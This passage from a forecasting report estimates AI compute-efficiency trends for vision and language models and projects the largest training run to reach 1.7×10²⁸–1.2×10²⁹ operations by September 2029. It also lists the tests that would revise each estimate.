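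The rates and ranges are judgements based on the evidence above. For vision compute, 16 months is a safer central estimate of the halving time than nine because it comes from training networks to the same target, and recent designs have improved slowly. The 40-fold end of the range corresponds to the 6.7-month halving time that Erdil and Besiroglu's equation gives at 80% accuracy. For language, the range is 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, and the low end suits small models or a period when compute stops growing. The forecast for the largest training run does not include efficiency gains. Its low end assumes that the run uses a constant share of the world's chips, and its high end assumes that the fivefold trend continues. Starting from GPT-6 Astra, the forecast is between 1.7 × 10²⁸ and 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations by September 2029.

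Each forecast also needs an observation that would change it. For vision compute, the most useful test would be to repeat Hernandez and Brown's experiment with current networks. RMT-S reached 84.1% accuracy in 2023 with 4.5 billion operations per image. If the training compute needed for a given accuracy halves every 16 months, some network should now reach 84.1% with about a fifth of the training compute. No network in the fixed-size record reaches it with substantially fewer operations per image, but training compute also depends on the number of epochs, and designers seldom report how few a network needs. If a direct test found a saving of less than twofold, the forecast's halving time should lengthen to at least three years.

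The key test for language models is repeating the scaling experiments at 10²⁰ operations or more. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM stopped widening at that scale, the extrapolated gains at the frontier would be too large. Quarterly chip sales and the length of training runs are the main indicators of how large the largest training run will be. Epoch AI already sees some signs that growth in chip sales is slowing further, but they are not statistically significant. If the installed stock of chips grew 2-fold a year instead of 2.6-fold, the low end of the three-year forecast would drop from 18-fold to 8-fold, regardless of how efficient vision models became.
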